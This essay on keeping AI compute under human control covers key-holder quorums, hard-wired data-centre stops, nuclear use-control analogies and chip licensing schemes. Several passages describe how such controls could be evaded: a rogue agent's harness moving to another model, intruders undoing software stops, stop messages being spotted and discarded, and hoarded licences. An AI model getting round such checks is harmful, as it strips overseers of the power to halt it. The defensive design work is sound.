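Two holders should be enough to stop a run if failing to stop a dangerous one would be 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, one holder should be enough. For starting or resuming a run, three holders are enough if a dangerous run would be 50 times as bad as an idle cluster, but the laboratory should require four if it would be 1,000 times as bad. Changing the rules should require a high quorum because it is the greatest of the three powers and most legitimate changes can wait a week for an absent holder to return.

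The laboratory needs reasonable values for c and u but only a rough estimate of the damage, because the ranges are wide. Weaknesses shared among the holders would make the result unreliable.

A low quorum for stopping makes sabotage and false alarms more likely. With a two-of-five quorum, an attacker has a 2.3% chance of being able to halt the cluster, perhaps just before a deadline. One needless stop is usually tolerable because training runs save their progress at intervals, so the laboratory would lose only the work since the last save and the time it takes to resume. The signatures would also show whose keys were used to order the stop.

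Repeated stops are more serious, and the laboratory's original quorums protect poorly against them. If two of the five holders are saboteurs, they can stop the run again whenever the other three permit it to resume. Removing the two from the list takes four signatures, so they can block their own removal and keep a permanent veto over the laboratory's work.

Seven holders would solve this, with two required to stop a run, four to permit one and five to change the rules. The five honest holders could then remove the two saboteurs. The chance that an attacker could force a needless stop would rise to 4.4%, but every other risk in the calculation would fall. In general, the holders outside the smallest group that can order a stop must be numerous enough to change the rules.

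Honest false alarms need a different response. If holders stop a run every week for no good reason, managers will want to raise the quorum, and holders who expect blame may hesitate in a real emergency. The laboratory could let two holders order a 24-hour stop and require a third to extend it. It should also review false alarms without punishing people who acted in good faith. If hospitals depended on an AI service, a sudden halt could hurt people, and the same calculation might then justify requiring three holders or using a more selective stop.

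### Two people and a coded lock

Nuclear forces have dealt for decades with the conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding lockout. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping weapons safe and under control, calls it the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the President has authorized its use and must never detonate otherwise.

The US military sets numerical targets for "never". Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Planners also measure "always". Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a military instruction for testing command as a system, including the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry out every necessary step.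 The laboratory would likewise need to test both whether a forged permission fails and whether a genuine stop order works.

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action. The protection comes from each person watching the other, not from dividing a secret between them. Key-holders who sign from different cities lose that protection, although they are harder to capture together. The rule is procedural, so it cannot stop two people who conspire or an armed group that seizes the weapon.

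A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code, so it works even against people who have the weapon and ignore the rules. US engineers at Sandia National Laboratories urgently developed the first PALs in the early 1960s, after a congressional committee raised concerns about American weapons based with NATO allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, the same trade-off shown in the table of quorums. Some early locks took a single four-digit code, whereas most modern US systems include a switch that accepts several codes.

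The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes these controls as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, so a lock may only need to hold until security forces recover the weapon. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats use control as a discipline alongside safety and security, and the weapons have separate safety mechanisms. Modern US requirements call for two independent "stronglinks", gateways that block the firing signal. One opens only for a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon may not store. The other typically opens only when sensors detect the expected flight path. Engineers usually design the two differently, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working.

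Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the launch code for US Minuteman missiles had once been eight zeros, and that commanders had chosen it to avoid delay. The US Air Force later denied that it had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. The dispute does not affect the documented history of PALs, because it concerns missile launch equipment and not the locks on bombs in Europe. Commanders who feared a lockout might plausibly want a weak code, and a laboratory's managers could face the same temptation before a deadline.

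Just as the enabling signal is kept out of the weapon, the permission key for an AI system can be kept out of the cluster. But a weapon can sit safely for decades without a code, and crews would enter a real one only in war, whereas an AI service is normally on, its customers notice every interruption, and it can do harm while its permission is still valid. The laboratory therefore needs a way to stop the system as well as a lock on starting it. Some US weapons have a separate command disablement system that lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion, but it is designed to prevent a weapon from being used, not to interrupt one already at work.

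A thief can also copy an AI model's weights without taking the laboratory's lock, whereas stealing a bomb with an internal permissive action link (PAL) means taking the lock too. Even if the quorum requirement worked perfectly on the laboratory's 10,000 chips, it would not affect a copy running elsewhere unless the chips there also required permission to run.

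## Stopping a data centre by hard-wired means

The key-holders' signatures have no effect until equipment acts on them. At the laboratory, that equipment would have to stop 10,000 chips even if the software that runs them no longer responded to commands. Factories solved a smaller version of this problem long ago with the emergency stop, the red button beside a press or a conveyor belt.

### A circuit that bypasses the control software

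In a common design, the machine's power flows through a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The electromagnet's current runs through the red button. Pressing the button breaks that current, the electromagnet releases the switch, and a spring opens it. The computer that controls the machine is not part of this circuit and cannot delay the stop. A broken wire in the circuit also stops the machine, so the circuit is default-off.

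Releasing the button must not start the machine again. A NIST report on machinery rules adds that the stop order must remain in force until someone specifically overrides it. Engineers can do this by running the electromagnet's current through a second contact that closes only while the electromagnet is on. Once the current stops, pulling the button back out does not restore it until someone presses a separate reset button.

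The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because after a category 2 stop only the controls keep the machine still.

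The laboratory could adapt this circuit to its rule that two of five key-holders can stop a run by installing two key-operated switches in parallel, so that current would stop only when both were open. This would not strictly be an emergency stop, which ISO (2006), the international standards body, defines as starting with a single human action. A worker caught in a machine cannot wait for a colleague. A training run seldom presents that kind of danger, but a laboratory that feared a delay more than a false alarm could install only one switch.

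Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes the emergency stop as a backup rather than the main way to reduce risk. The laboratory would likewise normally use the console and keep the switches in case the console failed.

### Three places to cut

The switches could control the power to the chips, the connection to outside networks or the links between servers. The comparison below assumes 1,250 servers with eight chips each and a training run that saves its progress every half-hour.

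| | Power to the chips | Outside networks | Links between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All computing on the cluster | Customer access, remote control and any agent's actions on the internet | Training runs that use many servers |
| How soon | In less than a second | Almost at once | At the next exchange of data, usually within seconds |
| What is lost or damaged | Up to half an hour of training, and perhaps a few servers that fail to restart | Unfinished transfers and transactions | Up to half an hour of training |
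| What continues | Storage, if it has a separate supply, and everything at other sites | The training run and any agent working inside the cluster | Any model that fits on one server |
| Software that could reverse it | Remote controls for breakers, power strips and servers | Firewall and router management | Management of the network switches |

Engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts. If the key-holders opened a switch where the public supply enters the building, batteries would take over immediately and generators soon afterwards, and the run could continue for days. The switch has to be on the cables that feed the chips, downstream of the batteries and generators.

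Storage should have a separate power supply, since a sudden outage can corrupt files and investigators will want the logs. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which requires a means of isolating a machine from every energy source, similarly lets certain circuits stay connected, for example to protect information. The cooling system may also need to keep running for a few minutes. At a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, operators might have to disconnect the chips in stages to avoid disturbing the electricity grid.

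For a training run, a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, seems better than a category 1 stop, which would let the software save the run before a hardware timer cut the power. An immediate cut loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 chip-hours, which would cost $7,500 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. That is small compared with the cost of restarting the cluster. If a restart takes four hours, the idle chips cost $120,000 whichever category the laboratory chooses. A category 1 stop would also leave software that the key-holders no longer trust running for several more minutes.

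The cut must also be hard to undo. Each server contains a small management computer that runs whenever the server is plugged in and can switch on the rest of it by remote command. A stop that worked by sending these computers a shutdown command would be a software setting that an intruder could reverse. Many power strips and large breakers also accept commands over a network, so the key-operated switch should control a breaker that doesn't. The Machinery Regulation requires an isolator to be lockable if the operator cannot always check that the power is still off. The laboratory's key-holders cannot check this when they are away from the site.

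A locked breaker is not enough to enforce the rule against automatic restarts. Owners often set servers to turn on when power returns, and many schedulers resume interrupted jobs. If a key-holder closed the breaker to let an electrician test a cable, the dangerous run might restart by itself. Resetting the circuit should therefore require the same three key-holders as permitting a run.

Disconnecting the outside networks costs less than cutting the power and can prevent the theft of a model, which a power cut may come too late to stop. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Two people who need ten minutes to reach their switches would be too late, so an automatic system should also be able to disconnect the networks. It should disconnect every route, including the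 separate line or mobile connection that many data centres keep for repairs. Remote staff could then no longer see what the cluster was doing or send it a stop order, which is another reason to let permissions expire.

Cutting the links between servers is a more selective way to stop a data centre. In a large training run, the chips must constantly combine their results, so the run stalls without these links. The simplest way to disconnect thousands of cables is to remove power from the network switches that connect them. The laboratory might also have to cut the slower network that links servers to storage, since someone could reroute the run through it. But the eight chips inside each server would still be connected to each other. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a server can hold the whole terabyte model, and 1,250 copies could continue to work. This cut would therefore suit a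 laboratory worried about what a model might become with more training, but would do little about an agent that is already misbehaving.

### The British advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous AI agents on August 20, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

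Both cuts are needed because an agent combines a model with a harness, and the two are often on different computers. The harness is an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. If the laboratory stopped its cluster, a harness on an office server could connect to another company's model and continue the task. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness may need only 20 to 30 lines of code and can exist anywhere on the internet. Stopping one harness leaves the model available to every other harness with access to it. Blocking the harness's network access stops it from reaching outside systems or finding a replacement model.

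How much disruption a power or network cut causes depends on how the organisation has arranged its computers. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access with the model hosted locally. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares machines with other work to one on dedicated hardware, where a power cut would stop only the agent. An agent at the strictest network level has no outside connection to cut, so stopping it would require the power switch or a command from inside.

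As Turner describes it, the advice does not ask for hard-wired controls, and an organisation could presumably follow it with a firewall rule. But the NCSC also warns that agents might discover and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, and it recommends several layers of isolation. That is a reason to make at least one layer a physical disconnection that no software can reverse.

Few organisations seem to have even a software kill switch. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The company had forecast 60%. It works in security and has an interest in such gaps, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

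### A kill switch without a person

A shutoff for the whole building stops thousands of chips at once. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, instead puts the switch inside the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, and a circuit on the chip then disables or slows the computation.

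The circuit monitors data on its way to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. When it detects a message, it checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter to prevent an old message from being replayed. The circuit has no software interface that a program could use to switch it off.

Forzani implemented the design in detailed circuit descriptions of two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted valid messages and rejected repeated ones. The design takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. These results suggest that the added area and delay are negligible, but they come from circuit descriptions, not from a manufactured AI chip under attack.

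Delivering the message is harder, since it has to pass through a computer that an attacker may control. Forzani therefore hides the message in ordinary-looking sentences, encoding its bytes in the numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. However, software that measures how predictable a text is can pick out these sentences, and the program that decodes them behaves differently from a model doing its normal work. An attacker who noticed either sign might discard the message, and the chip would continue to run, a weakness that default-off designs avoid.

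The chip checks only that the message came from a holder of the secret key, so it can enforce a decision that no person has made, as it would with licences that a server signed automatically. If the monitor is an automatic program, the effective authority belongs to the people who write its rules, anyone who can feed it false information, and anyone who obtains the key. An intruder could stop the chips by taking over the monitor, or keep them running by blocking its messages.

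The laboratory could still use automatic triggers by letting a monitor stop the chips and reserving the restart for three key-holders. Forzani's circuit would need some changes for this. Its tests covered "toggle" behaviour, which suggests that the same kind of message turns the chip off and back on, so the monitor's key could also restart the chips.

### The key in the refinery

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. This system is a separate set of controllers that shuts down the plant when conditions become dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) calls Triton the first publicly reported malware to target such a system. If the attack had worked, the plant could have kept running in an unsafe state, risking severe damage and deaths.

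The controllers had a physical safeguard, a key switch on the front panel. Engineers could change a controller's instructions from another computer when the switch was in the "program" position, but the "run" position was supposed to prevent this. The security company Dragos reported that the switch was in the program position during the attack, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* differs slightly, reporting that someone had left the software on an engineering workstation in program mode, but it also describes the system as open to changes when it should not have been.

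Someone had probably turned the key for legitimate work and left it in that position, perhaps to save a trip next time. From then on, anyone who could reach the controller over the network could get past a safeguard that should have required a person at the panel.

The plant escaped physical damage because the controllers detected a fault in the altered code and shut the process down. This default-off behaviour worked even though the key switch had not. The owner still lost production. Jeffries and colleagues report that the safety system's support team failed to identify an attack, and that the company called in cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. The US Treasury later attributed the attack to a Russian research institute, and US prosecutors charged one of its employees.

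After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode, and to remove the key and secure it. The laboratory could also buy a lock that releases its key only in the "run" position. Staff could then check the key safe to see whether anyone had left the switch in another position. The switch should also physically disconnect the line used for changes. If it only sent a signal to a program, an attacker who controlled that program could ignore the signal.

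An emergency stop should have no mode that disables it. The machinery rules in the NIST report give a machine's selected operating mode priority over every control except the emergency stop, so the stop still works during maintenance. Jeffries and colleagues note that safety systems can use relays, which are simple electrical switches with a lower risk of cyberattack than programmable controllers. Relays can handle only simple logic, but that is enough to disconnect a cluster.

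### What remains after the power is off

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". He is right in principle, though the cuts described above suggest that he is a little optimistic. Dealing with everything outside the building is harder.

A local stop, like the quorum, does not affect a copy of the model's weights at another company's cluster or an unknown site, unless the chips there need a signed licence.

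A stop also doesn't undo earlier actions. Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff would have to find out whether it was pending, completed or still possible to stop. Changes to customer records would also remain. At the laboratory, an agent might have scheduled a job on a rented server the day before, and that job would start on time even if the cluster had no power.

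Passwords and access keys can also remain valid after the agent is stopped, and a copy of the agent elsewhere could use them until they expire or somebody cancels them. The NCSC recommends giving agents credentials with the shortest workable lifetime, which helps with stopping agents as well as with preventing theft. The laboratory should keep a list of the credentials its agents hold and the systems they can reach, on a computer that will still have power after the stop. Otherwise staff would first have to work out what the agents had access to.

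These remnants also affect the restart. The refinery's repeated failures show how easily operators can treat a symptom and leave the intruder in place. Before the three key-holders permit another run, somebody should check the outstanding transactions, scheduled jobs and credentials, and find the reason for the stop.

### Harm to people who rely on the service

The case for cutting power early depends on a mistaken stop doing little harm. That is a fair assumption for a training run, but the same cluster might also process a hospital's queries or a bank's customer enquiries. Vermeer points out that shutting off a data centre stops everything in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He doubts that companies would use a kill switch if they faced no liability for failing to.

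Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business processes overnight. In the same article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argued that smaller companies are at greater risk, because many depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives. Neither estimates the damage, which would depend heavily on whether customers had a fallback and how much warning they received.

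Barlet advises customers not to rely on a single provider. That would reduce the harm, and it might also make key-holders less reluctant to order a stop. But software that automatically switches a hospital to a second model when the first stops responding does what Nguyen fears a rogue agent's harness would do. An organisation could allow automatic switching for a short list of essential services and require a person to approve it for any agent that can act on outside systems.

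The laboratory can limit the damage more directly by separating research from customer service. If 8,000 chips do research and 2,000 serve customers, each group should have its own power circuit, outside connection and pair of key switches. Key-holders could then cut off the research chips immediately and give the customer chips a category 1 stop, with a few minutes to finish open requests and redirect users. Storage and management networks would also have to be separate, since an agent on the research chips might otherwise move to the customer chips while they still had power.

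## Chips that stop without a signed licence

A key-operated switch controls only the equipment wired to it, so it cannot stop 1,000 chips that have been stolen and taken to another country, or a second cluster whose owner refuses to let the key-holders in. For such cases, some engineers propose AI chips that compute only while they have a usage licence, a signed and limited permission that somebody has to keep renewing.

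A shielded or offline chip may never receive an order to stop, the kind of order Forzani's design relies on, so Petrie chose a design in which chips are off by default. Anyone who wants to use the chips has to obtain a message containing a licence, and blocking all messages only makes the chips stop.

### From random number to halt

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, calls Petrie's embedded off-switch the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. The blocks work independently and follow the same steps.

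1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer, the party that holds the private key.
3. If the authorizer agrees, it signs a licence for that number and returns it through the owner.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid for its number, the block adds a specified amount to its allowance.
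5. The block subtracts one for each operation and halts its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

Nobody has to trust the network in between, because an altered or forged licence fails at the fourth step. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, gives only 3.65 trillion. Ten thousand blocks per chip would give the printed total. With the smaller total, the chance is even lower, about 10⁻²⁶.

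The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie acknowledges that fitting in so many blocks could still complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

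The large number of blocks is the main protection. An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding logic. Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip, including one that uses no cryptography. This block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each monthly licence must supply 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After five years the licences would have revealed about half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year at one guess per second. That seems optimistic, because if each wrong guess triggers a new random selection, an attacker has a three-in-four chance of getting each bit right and would need about 1.8 million attempts on average, or roughly three weeks.

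Because a chip's allowance starts from zero each time the chip powers on, a thief who unplugs a chip can't use it without a new licence, however long the old one was. The key-operated power switches would also work better, because cutting the power would erase every allowance in the cluster, and nobody could resume the run without new licences. But an ordinary power failure would have the same effect, and if it happened at night, the laboratory would have to wake three key-holders before any chip could work again.

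### How long a stop takes

When an authorizer stops signing, the chips carry on until their licences run out. Suppose a licence lasts for a time L and the authorizer issues a new one at regular intervals R, each replacing the last. Then

longest outage the chips always survive = L − R

delay before a refusal takes effect = between L − R and L

| Licence length | Renewal | Outage the chips always survive | Delay before they stop |
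|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 1 day | Every day | None | Up to 1 day |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23 hours | 23 to 24 hours |
| 4 days | Every day | 3 days | 3 to 4 days |
| 3 months | Every month | 2 months | 2 to 3 months |

Every hour of protection against an outage therefore adds an hour to the minimum delay before the chips stop. To survive a three-day delay like the one the jammed safe caused at the DNS root, the laboratory would need four-day licences renewed daily. A dangerous run could then continue for at least three days after the key-holders refused to extend it. Renewing more often lengthens the average delay. With one-day licences, it rises from 12 hours to almost 24, because the chips nearly always have a fresh licence when the key-holders refuse.

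The laboratory can accept a longer delay at its own site because it can also cut the power there. The delay matters more for a cluster that nobody can enter.

Very short licences increase the amount of data that chips must send out. Petrie notes that each chip sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, which may worry operators of isolated data centres because stolen data could look the same. For 10,000 chips, that is 100 megabytes per renewal. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 27 years of daily renewals or 14 months of hourly ones, but a single random number could hold a short password.

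### Counting operations instead of hours

These delays assume that a licence expires at a fixed time. Petrie's blocks count operations instead, so they don't need a clock, which an attacker might slow down or reset. Counting also caps how much computing can still be done after a refusal. That is arguably the better limit for a training run, where the concern is how much more training the model receives.

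A licence that limits use rather than time is a poor limit on an agent already at work, because nobody can say when the allowance will run out. A one-day licence lasts two days on a chip that is busy half the time. An owner could also save up allowances on purpose. Suppose the laboratory used only 1,000 of its chips for a month, leaving the others switched on but idle and collecting a licence for each of them every day. When the authorizer stopped signing, the 9,000 idle chips could run for another 30 days.

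Allowances can also build up by accident, because each licence adds to the chip's unused allowance. If the authorizer issued three days' worth of operations every day to guard against outages, even a chip in constant use would have 20 days' worth in reserve after ten days. The authorizer should therefore build the reserve once and then replace only what the chip has used, which requires trustworthy usage reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest such reports as a remedy for hoarding in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

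### Licences in the firmware of existing chips

An embedded off-switch requires a new chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) had earlier described a simpler version for existing chips. It uses firmware, the built-in, low-level software that controls a device.

Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and permits a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The chip does not compute until it has a licence with a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used before. It then counts down the cycles and checks for another licence when they run out. Petrie's example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz, or twice as long at half the speed.

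To prevent a licence from being reused, the chip has to record it in memory that the chip's owner cannot alter. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If it has 100 and blows one per licence, each licence must last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The number of fuses, rather than any judgement about risk, would then set the delay before a stop. A chip could avoid this limit by sending a random number with each request, as the embedded blocks do.

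Switching the chip off erases the rest of its current licence but not unused licences in storage, so an owner could stockpile them. Petrie proposes that the authorizer require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it more.

The firmware also contains the authorizer's public key, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the authorizer's key or remove the licence check. Petrie recommends that a regulator decide on licences, because the manufacturer has commercial interests, but the manufacturer would still share control through its signing key. Firmware is also easier to attack physically than circuits spread across the chip.

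### A processor that checks rules

Both designs can only let a chip run or stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that can also enforce rules about what they compute. Its design, flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls. If someone breaches the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the AI chip.

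A rule might limit the number of calculations used to produce any one model. To enforce it, each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with a separate count for each. If one chip does 2,000 calculations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000 because it counts the first 2,000 twice. Separate counts give the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, so the laboratory's list would need about 0.3 megabytes.

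A developer could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were outside data. To slow this down, the guarantee processor could hold back unexplained data for three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ calculations per run, a developer who wanted ten times as many would then need at least 30 months.

Because such rules will need revision, the update process is probably the most important part of the design. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if k of n named parties have signed them, and it counts each party once. Changing a number within a set range might require a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might require a larger one. An update can also change who approves later updates, so a large enough quorum can transfer control to somebody else.

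An owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add licences that each specify the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. A chip with older rules stops when its current licence ends, so with three-month licences an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. These licences would not depend on a random number sent by the chip, so they could arrive through a data diode, a one-way link that lets nothing out. This would remove the worry about smuggled data.

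The parties could also agree on a minimum that no update can remove, such as the right to run at reduced speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips without a licence drop to 1% of their normal performance. The laboratory's cluster would then do the work of 100 chips, enough for some urgent tasks but hardly for a large training run. The serious drawback of a permanent minimum is that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

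| | Embedded off-switch | Firmware licensing | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the licence | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The chip's own firmware | A separate guarantee processor |
| What it can limit | Operations | Clock cycles | Calculations per model, location, size of cluster and other rules |
| Who can change the check later | Nobody | Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key | The k of n parties that the device recognises |
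| Chips already in use | No | Possibly, with an update | Possibly, with an added component |
| Proponents' estimate of the time needed | Years | One year at best | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |

### How close these designs are to use

The embedded off-switch is a paper design, and its area and security figures are estimates. The one-year estimate for firmware licensing dates from 2024 and relied on public documents suggesting that the H100 had the necessary security features. Intel has sold related products, processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still describes mechanisms that enforce rules on AI chips as largely policy proposals.

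A flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help show what kind of work the chip is doing. Enforcing a rule against an owner who wants to break it would require much more. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. An essay published by the US think tank IFP, and written by someone who also worked on the flexHEG reports, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million that would end with a mature prototype and leave production to industry.

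Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest data centres now under construction, but that looks unlikely. Manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into their chips, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, flexHEG chips would therefore replace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate adding 1–2% to a data centre's cost, and 5% to satisfy a regulation. These are targets, and nobody has yet built a system to test them.

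US legislation is moving faster, but towards locating chips rather than disabling them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced on March 26 that the committee had approved the bill, which targets the smuggling of AI chips to China. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Periodic inspections would meet this requirement, as would a system in which the chip answers signals from a server at a known location.

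According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed that package. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would also order a study of tamper prevention and of ways to verify what chips compute, and could lead to further requirements within two years of the study. Those requirements might eventually bring something like flexHEG into US law.

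Even tracking has been contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but later announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking software.

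A tracked chip keeps running after it reports the wrong location. It would stop only if its licence depended on passing the location check, and the bill's tracking options do not require that.

### Who signs ten million licences

The chips check a key, not a person, so human control depends on how the licences are signed. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model of how to govern AI agents, identifies whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governance authority. Petrie treats the choice of authorizer as outside the embedded design. The firmware proposal predicts that owners will automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and suggests that the authorizer's key could sign requests for approved chips immediately.

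At 1,000 blocks per chip, the laboratory needs ten million signatures per renewal, or about 2,800 a second to finish within an hour. No key-holder can sign that fast by hand, so a machine has to produce the signatures.

If that machine signs every licence the approval service requests, the laboratory is again relying on procedural control. The hardware would still stop a thief, but anyone who could edit the approver list or the service's code, including an AI agent, could obtain valid licences.

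One remedy is to make the signing machine require human approval. The laboratory could keep the licence key in a hardware security module (HSM) that first checks three key-holders' signatures on a message such as "Permit training on 10,000 chips until 11:00 Thursday". The HSM would then issue ten million licences and no more. Its firmware would be as important as the chips' circuits, because anyone who could change it would have effective authority over the chips.

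Alternatively, the key-holders could sign once for all the blocks. A computer can combine ten million random numbers, two at a time, into one short digest. Each block would receive the key-holders' signatures on that digest, along with 24 intermediate values proving that its own number was included. No machine would then hold a key that could issue licences by itself. The blocks would need extra circuitry to check the values, and the key-holders could not tell from the digest which chips they were licensing. But if every block rejected proofs longer than 24 steps, one approval could cover at most 16.8 million blocks, or about 16,800 chips, even if someone had added unauthorised numbers to the calculation.

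Either arrangement still depends on key-holders who read what they approve.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, whose chips would matter most, rejects the whole idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. The post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in Nvidia's chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

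It covers at least two attacks. In one, somebody steals the signing key and runs chips that should have stopped. The proponents have good replies to this, since quorums and separate keys for different batches of chips limit what a single theft can achieve. The design also puts thousands of varied blocks on each chip, which follows the principle of layered defences that Reber himself recommends.

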